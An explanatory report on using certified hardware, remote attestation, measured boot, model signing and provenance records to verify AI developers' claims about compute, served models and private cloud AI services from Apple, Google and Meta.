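# Can certified hardware and low-level software make advanced AI more accountable and safer?

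## What is low-level IT certification, and why apply it to AI?

Low-level IT is the equipment and basic software beneath an application: the chips, the firmware (small programs that a manufacturer builds into a device to start and control it), the start-up code, the operating system, the drivers that connect the operating system to each component, and the network devices, together with the supply chain that produced them. To certify a product or process, an independent body assesses it and states that it met a published standard at that time. Since at least 2018, researchers have proposed extending such certification to the machines on which companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI), so that outsiders could check what those companies tell them.

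At present, outsiders depend heavily on what developers tell them. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and its developer then has extra duties. The developer itself reports how many operations the training took. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European rules with the voluntary British system and with the rules of the United States, where a later executive order revoked the reporting requirement in January 2025. None of the three had an independent technical way to confirm how much computing a training run used, or whether a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

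Customers face a smaller version of the same problem. The AI company Anthropic, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), acknowledged that a user cannot check whether an answer came from the model the developer names. A routing service may have substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker may have altered the text before it reached the user. Help Net Security, in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), added that someone who tests a model for dangerous abilities cannot confirm that the company serves the same model to the public.

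The stakes are higher between rival states, and there is less goodwill. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, noted that leaders of several AI companies would prefer a collective slowdown to a race, but that competition makes it unattractive for any company or country to slow down alone. Each would want credible evidence that the others had limited the same work.

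### The layers beneath a model

The weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are at the top of the stack. Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta publishes, has about 400 billion of them and uses roughly 17 billion for each token, or fragment of text. (This design is called a "mixture of experts", the MoE in the headline above.) Weights are data, so they depend on other programs. A training program adjusts them, and a serving program later loads them and uses them to process each user's request.

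These programs usually run on many machines at once. A cluster network carries data between the machines, and an uplink connects the cluster to the outside world. Each machine's operating system and drivers control which programs run and which parts of the memory they may read. The machine, called the host computer, has an ordinary processor, memory and storage, plus several accelerator chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that do the bulk of the arithmetic. Firmware starts and controls each device. The lowest layers are the chip's design and the factory that made it.

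A fault in hardware or low-level software can corrupt the results of everything that runs on top of it. For example, an auditor might rely on a log of how much computing a training run used. Nvidia's H100 accelerator already contains counters that track arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power consumption, and several proposals would adapt them for this purpose. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a dishonest operator, because the counters are accessible through firmware interfaces and Nvidia's engineers designed them for debugging. If the counters were wrong, even an operating system that worked correctly would log a false number.

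A system's trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For the auditor's log, this includes the counter, the firmware that exposes it, the drivers and the program that writes the file. How far down the stack an outsider must check depends on whom they suspect. A customer worried about a careless cloud provider may trust the chip without checking it, while a government that suspects another government may want to know who designed the chip and who had access to it in the factory.

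### Certification, testing, attestation and provenance

People often use these four words loosely for any kind of check. A single accelerator card is enough to separate them.

An engineer might test the card by loading altered firmware and checking whether the card still starts. The result applies only to that card under that test. To certify the card, an independent body evaluates its design against a published standard and issues a statement covering that model with that firmware version. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), treats independent evaluation as a precondition for any certificate. It also distinguishes voluntary certification from licensing, under which a company may not release a product until it is certified, and notes the concern that compulsory schemes favour firms already in the market.

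Attestation is a machine's signed report of its own identity and the software loaded on it at a particular time, which a remote party can check. For example, the report could give a card's serial number and the version of the firmware it started with that morning. Provenance is a verifiable record of where hardware, software, data or weights came from and how they were made. For the card, that could be a series of signed receipts from the chip factory to the rack in the data centre.

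Certification and attestation each supply something the other lacks. The signature on an attestation report is only as trustworthy as the root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds a secret key. The other checks assume that this part works correctly, and anyone who extracts the key can sign a false report that looks genuine. People who did not build the chip therefore need a reason to trust this part, and a certificate from a body that examined its design and manufacture could provide one. But the certificate only describes a type of product on the date of assessment, and attestation can help show whether the machine in a given data centre still matches that description.

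In the technical proposals, the prover is the party that makes a claim about its computers, and the verifier is the party that checks it. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. It changes if the file changes, and it does not reveal the file's contents. A commitment is a hash handed over in advance, so that the sender cannot later change the file undetected. For example, a developer might give a regulator the hash of a model's weights on the day of release. If the developer hands over the weights after an accident a year later, a matching hash shows that the file is unchanged, but not how the developer made it.

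A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data secret and unaltered, even from the machine's owner. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) call this a "secure enclave" in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* and give the example of the iPhone, which stores face recognition data on a physically distinct part of the computer. Tamper-proof equipment prevents interference, while tamper-evident equipment lets it happen but leaves traces. Ansari argues that AI governance should aim for tamper-evidence, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, because no designer can promise to keep out a determined state.

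### Five claims an outsider may want checked

Proposals for verifying AI differ a good deal in what they would verify. Most of it comes down to five claims.

1. Which machines exist, and where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, describes agreements built on a compute threshold, a quantity of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Verifiers must then account for all computing power above the threshold, and the parties must first agree which types of chip to track. According to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, features in the hardware could support verifiable reports of a training cluster's location and configuration.

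2. What code ran. A developer may state that a filter for dangerous requests stood between the users and the model, or that a safety test ran as described. Attestation bears on this claim most directly. With some current chips, *AViD Workshop 2026* reports, a verifier can get evidence that nobody has tampered with the code and that the expected model has loaded, provided the verifier trusts the chip's designer and manufacturer.

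3. Which run produced these weights. The European threshold presupposes an answer, since it attaches duties to a model according to the computing spent on its training. Ansari lists several ways around such a threshold. A developer can train one model on the outputs of another (distillation), train a finished model further (fine-tuning), or spread a run across sites that report separately.

4. Which model serves users. This is the customer's question and the evaluator's. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, raised it about the companies that run models on behalf of others, and proposed a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations as a check. Participants at the AViD workshop thought the problem both technically tractable and commercially useful to solve, because a developer also wants to know if an insider has altered its model.

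5. What was not done. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would oblige states to accept continuous on-site verification that declared chips are not doing prohibited training. Where the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the operators would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved means would confirm that they stay off.

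A prover can support any of the first four claims with records about particular machines or files. The fifth needs an account of every relevant machine for the whole period. The auditor has to confirm that the company has left out nothing material, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the completeness problem.

An auditor can compare the computing a cluster could have delivered with the computing the developer's records explain. A cluster's capacity is roughly the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, times the duration. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations if they run at 40 per cent of peak for 30 days, which is just over the European threshold. If the developer's records explain 20 of those days, some 3.5 × 10^24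 operations remain unexplained, and the auditor can ask what the chips were doing on the other ten. Brundage and colleagues suggested this kind of comparison in 2020. It works only for chips the auditor knows about, so a claim that some computation was not done depends on a complete list of the machines that exist. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes monitoring all traffic in and out of a declared cluster, treats undeclared computers as a separate problem.

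### Accountability and safety

Accountability and safety are separate aims, though advocates of verification often promise both together. Accountability means that people must answer to someone who can find out which of them did what. Safety means fewer or smaller harms.

Accountability and safety can exist without each other. A company might prove that the model it serves is the one that outside evaluators examined, and the model might still help a user attack a hospital's network. The proof would settle responsibility after the attack but would not have prevented it. A company might also reduce harm by installing a filter that stops most such requests, even if no outsider could confirm that the filter exists.

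Accountability and safety affect each other. Brundage and colleagues (2026) expect that companies which anticipate independent review may invest in safeguards earlier, and that audit records would help courts assign liability or clear a company that had behaved responsibly. Security, the protection of the AI system and its surroundings against theft and tampering, also contributes to safety more directly. Sound firmware can keep an intruder from stealing the model's weights, whether or not anyone outside the company sees a report about it.

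In 2020 Brundage and colleagues gave three reasons why verifiable claims are not enough to make developers behave responsibly. First, narrow properties are easier to verify than broad ones such as safety, but the public mostly cares about the broad ones. Second, people may not check a claim even when they have the means to. Third, people who learn that a claim is false may lack the power to act. The third reason matters for accountability as much as for safety, because a signed report changes little if its recipient has no authority over the company that sent it.

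### Where the proposal came from

Guerreschi and Dhawan (2018) made an early version of the argument in *Case for a Trustless Computing Certification Body*, presented at a conference in Berlin on 30 April 2018. They called even the most stringent IT security certificates of the day "severely inadequate" for protecting citizens' rights, for enabling governments to enforce their own rules, and for providing a baseline for regulating the most critical deterministic subsystems of advanced AI. A deterministic subsystem, such as the code that checks an operator's credentials before a shutdown, always gives the same output for the same input and state. Their claim about AI therefore concerned the conventional software and hardware around a model, which reviewers can compare with a specification, not the model's learned behaviour.

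They proposed a new certification body with far stricter rules. They blamed the weakness of existing certificates overwhelmingly on powerful states that wanted to keep their ability to break into devices. They could be wrong about the cause even if the certificates were as weak as they said, which has to be judged from evidence about certified products. A later statement of the proposal, *Trustless Computing Paradigms*, last updated in May 2024, lists the control subsystems of advanced AI among its first targets. It extends scrutiny to processor design, chip fabrication and physical access to server rooms.

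The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues came from a different group, with authors from OpenAI, Google, Intel and many universities, and grew out of a workshop in April 2019. It made ten recommendations, several of them about institutions such as third-party auditing. One of the two on low-level IT asked industry and academia to develop security features for AI accelerators. Secure enclaves then existed only on general-purpose hardware, and the report warned that adding them to specialised chips could require new investment for each design. The slowdown from using an enclave looked tolerable at small scale. In one experiment, a pass through the training data for a small image-recognition model took 12.9 minutes inside an enclave and 12.3 minutes outside it, although the final accuracy was lower inside the enclave, at 90.8 per cent compared with 92.4 per cent.

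The other recommendation asked at least one AI laboratory to measure the computing used in a single project in great detail and report whether others could adopt the method. No common standard existed, and a count of operations alone does not capture differences between them, since an operation on 8-bit numbers needs less hardware than one on 64-bit numbers. The recommendation did not ask for comprehensive accounting everywhere because of its cost.

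Hardware makers have since met part of the first request. Some AI accelerators now offer trusted execution and remote attestation, although *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current versions as typically unsuited to large-scale training or to serving the most powerful models. Outsiders still depend on developers' own statements. In 2026 Brundage and colleagues described companies as "checking their own homework" and set out four levels of assurance for audits. The highest level, which includes hardware attestation, is designed to hold up against a company that takes every opportunity to deceive. They judged that level not yet feasible but thought it might be ready by late 2027 if large investments began soon.

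## What can a certified machine prove about the software and model it runs?

The strictest of those audits would rely on hardware attestation, a chain of hashes and signatures that starts from a secret key inside a chip and can extend to the model's weights. An outsider can check every calculation in the chain, but most links also depend on the honesty of the chip maker, the software author or the evaluator.

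### How a machine reports on itself

Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that the message hasn't changed since it was signed. In an attesting machine, the root of trust holds the private key. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company fuses this key into its Blackwell GPUs when it makes them, and no software, firmware or host computer ever has access to it.

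The verifier also needs to know that the public key belongs to a real chip and not to a program imitating one. The chip's maker therefore signs a short file that links the key to the device. Engineers call this file a certificate, but "key certificate" is a clearer name, because the file shows only that the maker recognises the chip as its own, not that an independent body has certified it.

The signature identifies the chip but not the software on it. To identify the software, the machine uses measured boot, in which each component hashes the next one before starting it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a computer with three layers. A start-up program in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the program that chooses and loads an operating system. The bootloader hashes the kernel, the core of that operating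 system. No component reports its own hash, because a malicious bootloader could report the hash of a good one.

The machine keeps the results in a register that software can extend but not overwrite. The update rule is:

new register = H(old register, H(component))

Here H is the hash function, and the comma means the machine joins the two values before hashing them. The register returns to a fixed starting value only when the machine restarts.

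A toy example shows how this works. Suppose each component's hash is a number below 100, and the machine updates the register by multiplying it by 3, adding the component's hash and keeping the last two digits. If the firmware, bootloader and kernel have hashes of 12, 45 and 30, the register goes from 0 to 12, then 81, then 73. Loading the kernel before the bootloader gives 43, so the final value depends on the order as well as the contents. An attacker could still get 73 by using a malicious bootloader with a hash of 46 and an altered kernel with a hash of 27. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such replacements.

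In many computers, the registers are in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. A TPM does not collect the measurements itself, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, so the result also depends on the component that supplies them. The machine also keeps a log of what it loaded. The verifier uses the log to recompute the final value of the registers, and a mismatch shows that the log is false.

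Confidential virtual machines use a shorter chain. A virtual machine is a self-contained computer made of software, and one physical server can run several. Imamura (2026) explains in *Attestable Audit* that processors with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP hash the virtual machine's starting memory at launch and include that hash in the report. The processor also isolates this memory from the server's own operating system, so that operating system is no longer part of the trusted computing base. After launch, a part of the Linux kernel called the Integrity Measurement Architecture can keep hashing files as programs open them and extend a protected register with each hash.

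An operator could still save a good report and send it again after changing the software. To prevent this, the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the machine must include in the report before signing it. This proves that the machine signed the report after receiving the nonce, but not when it took the measurements, which may date from the last restart.

The verifier makes four checks on the report it receives. The key certificate must lead to the maker's published key, and the maker must not have revoked it. The signature and the nonce must both match. Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are previously published hashes of approved components.

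### The parties to a check

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published the architecture by Birkholz and colleagues as RFC 9334. This informational document prescribes no message format, but it gives the parties standard names. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, and the verifier appraises it. The relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision, such as whether to let a server handle medical records. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware's ability to measure and sign. A reference value provider supplies the approved hashes.

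The parties can exchange these messages in two ways. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to anyone who needs it. In the background-check model, the attester gives the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier of its choice. A regulator that distrusts a cloud company's choice of verifier would prefer the background check, and could even run the verifier itself. It would then have to protect the evidence, because Birkholz and colleagues warn that evidence reveals a great deal about a machine's internal state, including any weak firmware that an attacker could target.

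The architecture allows one organisation to hold any combination of roles, so a chart that shows outsiders five roles may represent only two companies. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, calls enforcement essential. It says a verifier must be able to grant or withhold something depending on whether a check passes, because results that go into an unread log have no effect on security.

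### Joining a processor's report to an accelerator's

A large model does most of its calculations on GPUs, so a report from the server's processor covers only part of the machine. A report from the GPU alone is also incomplete, because the confidential virtual machine on the processor controls what goes to the GPU. The virtual machine and the GPU exchange keys to encrypt the data that passes between them.

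Intel (2026) describes how its Trust Authority service combines the two reports. A program in the virtual machine collects one from the processor and the other from the GPU's driver, and sends both to Intel. Intel checks the processor's report and forwards the GPU's to Nvidia. Nvidia compares the GPU's measurements with its own reference values and returns a signed result, which Intel includes in its own signed result. Intel's sample output records, for each GPU, whether debugging is off, whether the nonce matches, whether the key certificate is still valid, and which driver and firmware versions are present. A single true-or-false field summarises the results for all the GPUs.

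Nvidia therefore made the GPU, issued its key certificate, published the reference values and judged the result. Intel's service can instead check the GPU's report with a locally deployed verifier, so it depends less on Nvidia's remote service being available. But the local verifier still gets its reference values and the status of key certificates from Nvidia, so a regulator who relies on the result depends on Nvidia's honesty as much as before.

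Three generations of Nvidia data-centre chips now support this. For Hopper, the oldest, Nvidia lists a single-GPU mode for the H100 and H200 and a separate mode, Protected PCIe, for machines with several GPUs. Blackwell systems such as the HGX B200 and B300 can protect up to eight GPUs together and encrypt the links between them. For Rubin, the newest, Nvidia describes a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors that forms one protected domain. Nvidia reported that such racks were already running in 2026 at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and other providers. However, a rack can run without its confidential mode. Nvidia also publishes reference measurements for some of its network devices.

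Confidential mode slows GPUs modestly, according to Nvidia's own figures. The company advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance. When it tested serving a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on B300 GPUs, confidential mode reduced tokens per second by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, depending on the load. The test did not cover training.

Attesting a whole rack is harder than attesting one card. In a June 2026 conference talk, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed problems the industry had yet to solve. Suppliers implement attestation inconsistently, and standards for verifiers' policies have gaps. Verifiers also need proof that the parts belong together. Otherwise an operator could pass the verifier's nonce to a sound GPU elsewhere and present its valid report as coming from the GPU in the rack.

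### Where the reference values come from

All of these comparisons depend on correct reference values. Imamura notes that if a software company publishes just a hash, a verifier can confirm only that something with that hash is running. Several kinds of provenance record can connect the hash to a program that somebody has examined.

The most direct way to link a reference hash to source code is a reproducible build. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a build process turns it into the file that the machine runs. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical file. The verifier can then read the source, build the program and calculate the reference hash without having to trust the author.

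Many programs do not build reproducibly, and many companies keep their source secret. In either case, the next best evidence is a signed build record. In-toto, a common format for such records, identifies a file by its hash and attaches a signed statement about it. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework specifies what a build record should contain, such as the source, the build service and its settings, and grades how well the service resists tampering. An outsider who accepts the record must trust whoever operates the build service.

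A verifier can place some of that trust in a TEE instead. Imamura starts from a 2025 method by Daniel Hugenroth and colleagues, who run the build inside protected hardware. The hardware signs a report that contains hashes of the source code and build settings, along with a measurement of the finished program. Imamura adds a second protected program that inspects the same source for flaws and signs its findings together with the source's hash. A verifier who sees the same source hash in both reports, and the same program measurement on the running server, can connect the findings to the server without seeing the code. The build and inspection programs must be public so that the verifier can check them rather than take them on trust.

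Imamura's small prototype ran a security scanner on a Python script inside an Intel processor's protected area and produced a valid signed result, but it did not carry out the rest of the chain. The design also lets a developer run many inspections and disclose only the favourable ones. Cryptography does not prevent this, so Imamura recommends that the relying party prescribe the inspection in advance.

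A bill of materials lists the components inside a program, so that when someone finds a flaw in a shared library, the owner can see which products contain it. Versions for AI also list training datasets and the earlier models the developer started from. Sharif points out in an individual draft submitted to the IETF that two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, record this lineage without cryptographic verification. A developer can sign the list, which makes it harder to disown later, but the signature is still valid if the developer left out an embarrassing dataset.

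Model signing applies to the finished weights. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how a program hashes every file in the model and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, which the publisher signs. Anyone who downloads the model can repeat the hashing and compare the results with the manifest. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a model-signing specification that works with models of any size or format. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has used it since March 2025 for every model of its own in its NGC catalogue. Google's Kaggle, where developers also share models, has adopted it too, according to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025).

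The signature adds the publisher's identity to what a bare hash shows, but it does not show how the publisher made the files. OpenSSF described more detailed records, covering things such as the sources of training data and the hardware used, as a later step. A signed statement about training data would still be the publisher's own claim.

Whoever writes any of these records can show different versions of it to different people. A government might compel a cloud company to install a special build on one customer's server, and the company could give that customer a matching reference hash. A public transparency log makes this much harder to hide. Operators can add entries to the log but cannot quietly remove them, and the log issues a receipt for each new entry. If customers accept only software that has a receipt, the company must add the special build to the log, where others can find the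 entry. The Trusted Computing Group cautions that a log does not guarantee that anyone has inspected the software.

### Checking that a server runs the tested weights

Suppose an independent evaluator tested a model in March, and in June a regulator wants to know whether the company's server runs the same weights. More testing would not settle this. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) explains that red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) can expose faults but cannot establish that the served model is the expected checkpoint (saved version of the weights).

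The evaluator hashes every weight file, lists the hashes in a manifest and hashes the manifest to produce a final hash, w. The evaluator then tests those files and signs a report that contains w, a description of the tests and the scores. The developer signs the same manifest so that it can't later deny that these were its weights.

In June, the company starts a confidential virtual machine that contains an open-source serving program. The regulator's staff have already read the source, built the program and calculated the expected hash, s. When the serving program loads the weights, it hashes them by the same procedure and records the result, w′, in a protected register.

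The regulator now sends a nonce, n. The processor signs a report that contains n, the measurements of the virtual machine and its software, and w′. The GPU signs its own report that contains n and measurements of its firmware and driver. The regulator then makes the following comparisons.

| What the regulator checks | Who signed it | Whose honesty or care it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The processor's and GPU's key certificates lead to their makers' published keys | The two chip makers | The makers, who must give keys only to genuine chips and protect their own signing keys |
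| Both reports contain n | The processor and the GPU | The designers of the two chips, who must keep the private keys out of the operator's reach |
| The GPU's firmware and driver match the reference values | The GPU signed the measurements, and Nvidia the reference values | Nvidia, whose approved firmware must do what Nvidia claims |
| The measured server software matches s | The processor | The regulator's own reviewers, and the authors of the tools they used to build it |
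| w′ equals w | The processor signed w′, and the evaluator signed w | The reviewers, who must be right that the program hashes the weights it uses, and the evaluator, who must have tested the files it hashed |

If every comparison succeeds, the regulator has good evidence that a genuine processor started the reviewed program, and that this program loaded files identical to those the evaluator tested. A failed comparison may have an innocent cause, such as an engineer updating a driver before anyone published its new reference value.

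The reliability of the match between w and w′ depends heavily on the serving program. A dishonest program could hash the tested weights and then load different ones, and the processor would still sign w′. Imamura describes a similar arrangement, with secret weights behind an open-source server, and therefore makes trust in the weight hash depend on the verifier's confidence in the server's code. This is why the regulator's staff had to read the source code before they could rely on the check.

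The company could also show the regulator one compliant server and send its customers to others. To link the report to a particular conversation, the serving program can create the key pair for its encrypted connections inside the protected area and include a hash of the public key in the signed report. A customer who checks that their connection uses that key then knows that it ends inside the attested machine.

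*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes that a TPM sign a record for each answer. The record would contain hashes of the question, the answer and the weight manifest, along with the time, the device's identity and the version of the serving software. An auditor or court could later check it against the text that a user had kept. In the proposal, the auditor compares the weight hash with the vendor's published manifest. A regulator worried about the vendor's honesty would compare it with the evaluator's w instead. Such records can cover every answer that somebody submits for checking, but they cannot rule out other servers that issue no records.

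The example also assumed that the developer gave the evaluator its weights, which many developers would refuse to do. Imamura instead proposes running the tests inside a confidential virtual machine with a suitable GPU. The hardware would sign a hash of the weights, the test settings and the scores, and the evaluator would never hold the weights. The regulator would then depend less on the evaluator's honesty and more on the hardware and the published test program.

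Little of this requires new chips. *Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses how soon regulators could use various tools, rates attested serving as "near-term" and estimates that companies could comply with a mandate within two to three years. The main remaining work is integrating attestation into the services customers use.

### What independent certification adds

Every comparison in the example depends on a root of trust that produces no evidence about itself. The start-up program in read-only memory measures the bootloader, but nothing measures that program itself, so someone, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for it.

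An independent certificate would mean a regulator doesn't have to rely on the word of the manufacturer, which may have an interest in the outcome or answer to a rival government. To issue one, an assessor would examine whether the chip always measures a component before running it, whether a debugging connection can bypass the measurement, and whether software can access the private key.

The assessor would also need to examine how the factory creates and endorses each chip's signing key. Some manufacturers generate the key outside the chip and copy it in, so anyone who can read it on the way can later sign false reports. Others generate the key inside the chip, which avoids that danger, but an attacker on the production line could still persuade the manufacturer to endorse a public key that the attacker controls. The verifier could not detect either problem from the report, because the signature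 and the key certificate would both be valid.

Certification can also help the verifier judge how far to trust a valid signature. Birkholz and colleagues describe a range of protection, from a simple Bluetooth speaker that may be protected only by its sturdy housing to special hardware that resists attempts to open the chip or disturb its power supply. Devices at both ends of this range can produce reports in the same format. If a certificate listed the attacks the assessor had tried, a regulator could decide which reports to accept for which purpose.

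The certificate and the report have to refer to the same hardware and firmware. If a body certified a GPU with a particular firmware version, the verifier's policy can reject reports that give any other version. After a security flaw is found, the maker issues new firmware and revokes its endorsement of the old version, as Imamura describes. The new version may be safer, but it is not yet certified. Unless the certification body can assess updates quickly, regulators would have to choose between certified firmware with a known flaw and repaired firmware that no independent party has examined.

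According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of attestation depends on how well the maker implemented the TEE, how current the reference values are, and how trustworthy the vendor's attestation service is. Certifying the chip mostly helps with the implementation. Covering the other two would also require assessing the organisation that publishes the reference values and runs the service. How well certificates predict security in practice and how well these chips resist an owner with laboratory equipment are separate questions.

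### What stays unknown when every check passes

Some of the code stays closed even when the hardware is sound and the parties are honest. The regulator in the example could read the serving program but had to accept Nvidia's reference values for the GPU's firmware. Matching hashes show that the GPU runs the firmware Nvidia approved, but an outsider who cannot read that firmware can't learn from them what it does. Users can also be unsure what a measurement covers. A developer studying Hopper's attestation process asked on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* A certifier with access to the source code could answer such questions and publish a summary, which is one of the better arguments for having a certifier.

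Some components have no published reference values. When a verifier finds an unknown hash, it must either reject a machine that may be sound or ignore a component that may be unsound. Servers contain parts from many suppliers, so a common file format would make it easier for suppliers to publish values and for verifiers to use them. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* still listed one such format, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, as a draft in early 2026, although Nvidia already used it to share measurements for its network devices.

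Attestation can also miss later changes to a running machine. Nvidia describes it as typically a one-time event at start-up, before the virtual machine receives the key that decrypts the model. If an intruder exploits a bug in the serving program an hour later, the start-up measurements do not change, and a fresh nonce would only produce a new signature on the same values. Measuring files as programs open them catches some later changes, such as a replaced library, but not an attack that alters only the program's working memory. A machine can also change immediately after it passes a check. Repeated checks shorten the time a change can go unnoticed, but they detect only changes that the machine measures.

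The largest gap is between identifying a model and knowing how it will behave. With conventional software, a reviewer can trace a hash to source code and compare that code with a specification. Nobody can read a file of weights this way. The hash w can be traced only to the evaluator's tests, which cover a small sample of the requests users will make. If the model answered a question the evaluator never tried with dangerous instructions, every hash and signature in the example would still be correct.

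The same weights can also behave differently when the setup around them changes. The company can change the standing instructions sent with each request, remove a filter, or connect the model to a tool that sends emails, all without changing w. A regulator who cares about these settings must have the machine measure them too, and have the evaluator test the model with the same settings.

Even a slight change to the weights produces a completely different hash. Companies often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, a step called quantisation, which changes the hash even if the model's answers hardly change. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025), which ran safety tests inside a TEE, had to use a quantised model because of the hardware's limits. A company serving the full-precision version could not have used the hash from that test to show that it was serving the tested model.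 Hashes also don't show how much the weights changed, so the regulator cannot use them to tell harmless rounding from retraining that removed the model's safeguards. Someone has to test the new version or prove how the company derived it from the old one.

Proving only which model ran can still be valuable for accountability. *Attestable Audits* gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes. Its operator could prove in court that the model driving the car at that moment was the one that had passed an audit. The court could then consider whether the audit was good enough, without having to ask whether someone had secretly swapped the model. The proof's value for safety depends on how well the audit predicted the car's behavior on the road.

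## Where do AI companies and evaluators already use attestation?

Apple, Google and Meta attest the servers behind some of the AI features on phones. The models are too large to run on a phone, so the phone sends private data, such as emails or chat messages, to a data centre. All three companies promise that nobody there, including their own staff, can read it.

Apple made this promise in 2024 in *Private Cloud Compute*, which shares its name with the service. Meta described Private Processing for WhatsApp in 2025, and Google released Private AI Compute later that year. WhatsApp first used Private Processing for tasks such as summarising messages. Its Incognito Chat now runs on Private Processing too, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*.

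Anthropic has also published design material on the subject. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) draws on this material, but describes only the designs of Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the company Tinfoil as already in production.

### Who checks the server

Usually, the phone requests an attestation report from the server, checks it, and opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. The services differ in who decides whether to accept the report.

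In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, software on the user's device helps check the servers. Apple has released the source code of several components, including CloudAttestation, which builds and validates the servers' reports, and Thimble, which includes a program that works with CloudAttestation on the device, according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*. WhatsApp compares the server's measurements with a ledger that a third party keeps, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025).

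Google's phones rely on Google's internal check of a server's attestation report. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review of the service that the security consultancy NCC Group did for Google, describes the steps. The phone's software contains a public key, and a Google system called Keystore holds the matching private key. A front-end server can use the private key only if it presents a token from Borg Prime, the system that assigns work across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after verifying the server's attestation report. The request then goes to Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and the answer passes through a filter on its way back.

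Google also supplies the reference values, which its *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes as internal. Google runs the servers, decides whether to publish the approved measurements, and judges whether the servers match them, so users receive the company's own assessment of its machines.

In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud, using Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple committed to at least two roots of trust, from independent vendors, for any component that could leak user data if an attacker took it over. A single dishonest manufacturer should therefore not be able to forge all the evidence.

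Apple also decided not to rely on confidential virtual machines alone, since attackers may still learn secrets by watching such a machine from outside, so it treats everything from the firmware to the application, including the server's own operating system, as part of the trusted computing base. Inspectors therefore have more software to examine, but a weakness in the processor's isolation is less likely to be enough for an attack to succeed.

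### What outsiders can inspect

Apple lets outsiders examine the most. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anyone with a suitable Mac can download the programs in each release, run them in a virtual machine with demonstration models, modify them, and check that the transparency log is consistent. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an outside researcher using this environment found a serious flaw in the service in 2026 and received $150,000.

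Attestation could not have replaced that researcher's work, because flawed software matches its published hash too.

For the version on Google Cloud, Apple promised to publish all the programs and to give researchers access to live servers. It also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware in use. Google has built open-source host software that outsiders can inspect (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). But Apple planned to phase in the protections over a summer preview period, so the earliest users would not have had everything its June announcement described.

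Google's own service offered much less when it launched in November 2025. The company published hashes of the programs that handle user data and promised to let experts inspect the attestation evidence later. Anderson and colleagues found that only Google and the auditors it granted access to its internal systems could verify whether someone had compromised the service's components. They were also unsure whether the log covered some configuration files that might affect security.

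A smaller problem with the log was that different values might produce the same hash, even with a sound hash function. Google's documentation described joining three values with single spaces and hashing the result. If the values may contain spaces, "alice bob" followed by "charlie" produces the same text, and therefore the same hash, as "alice" followed by "bob charlie". Anderson and colleagues thought the practical effect was minimal, but recommended that Google specify what each value may contain.

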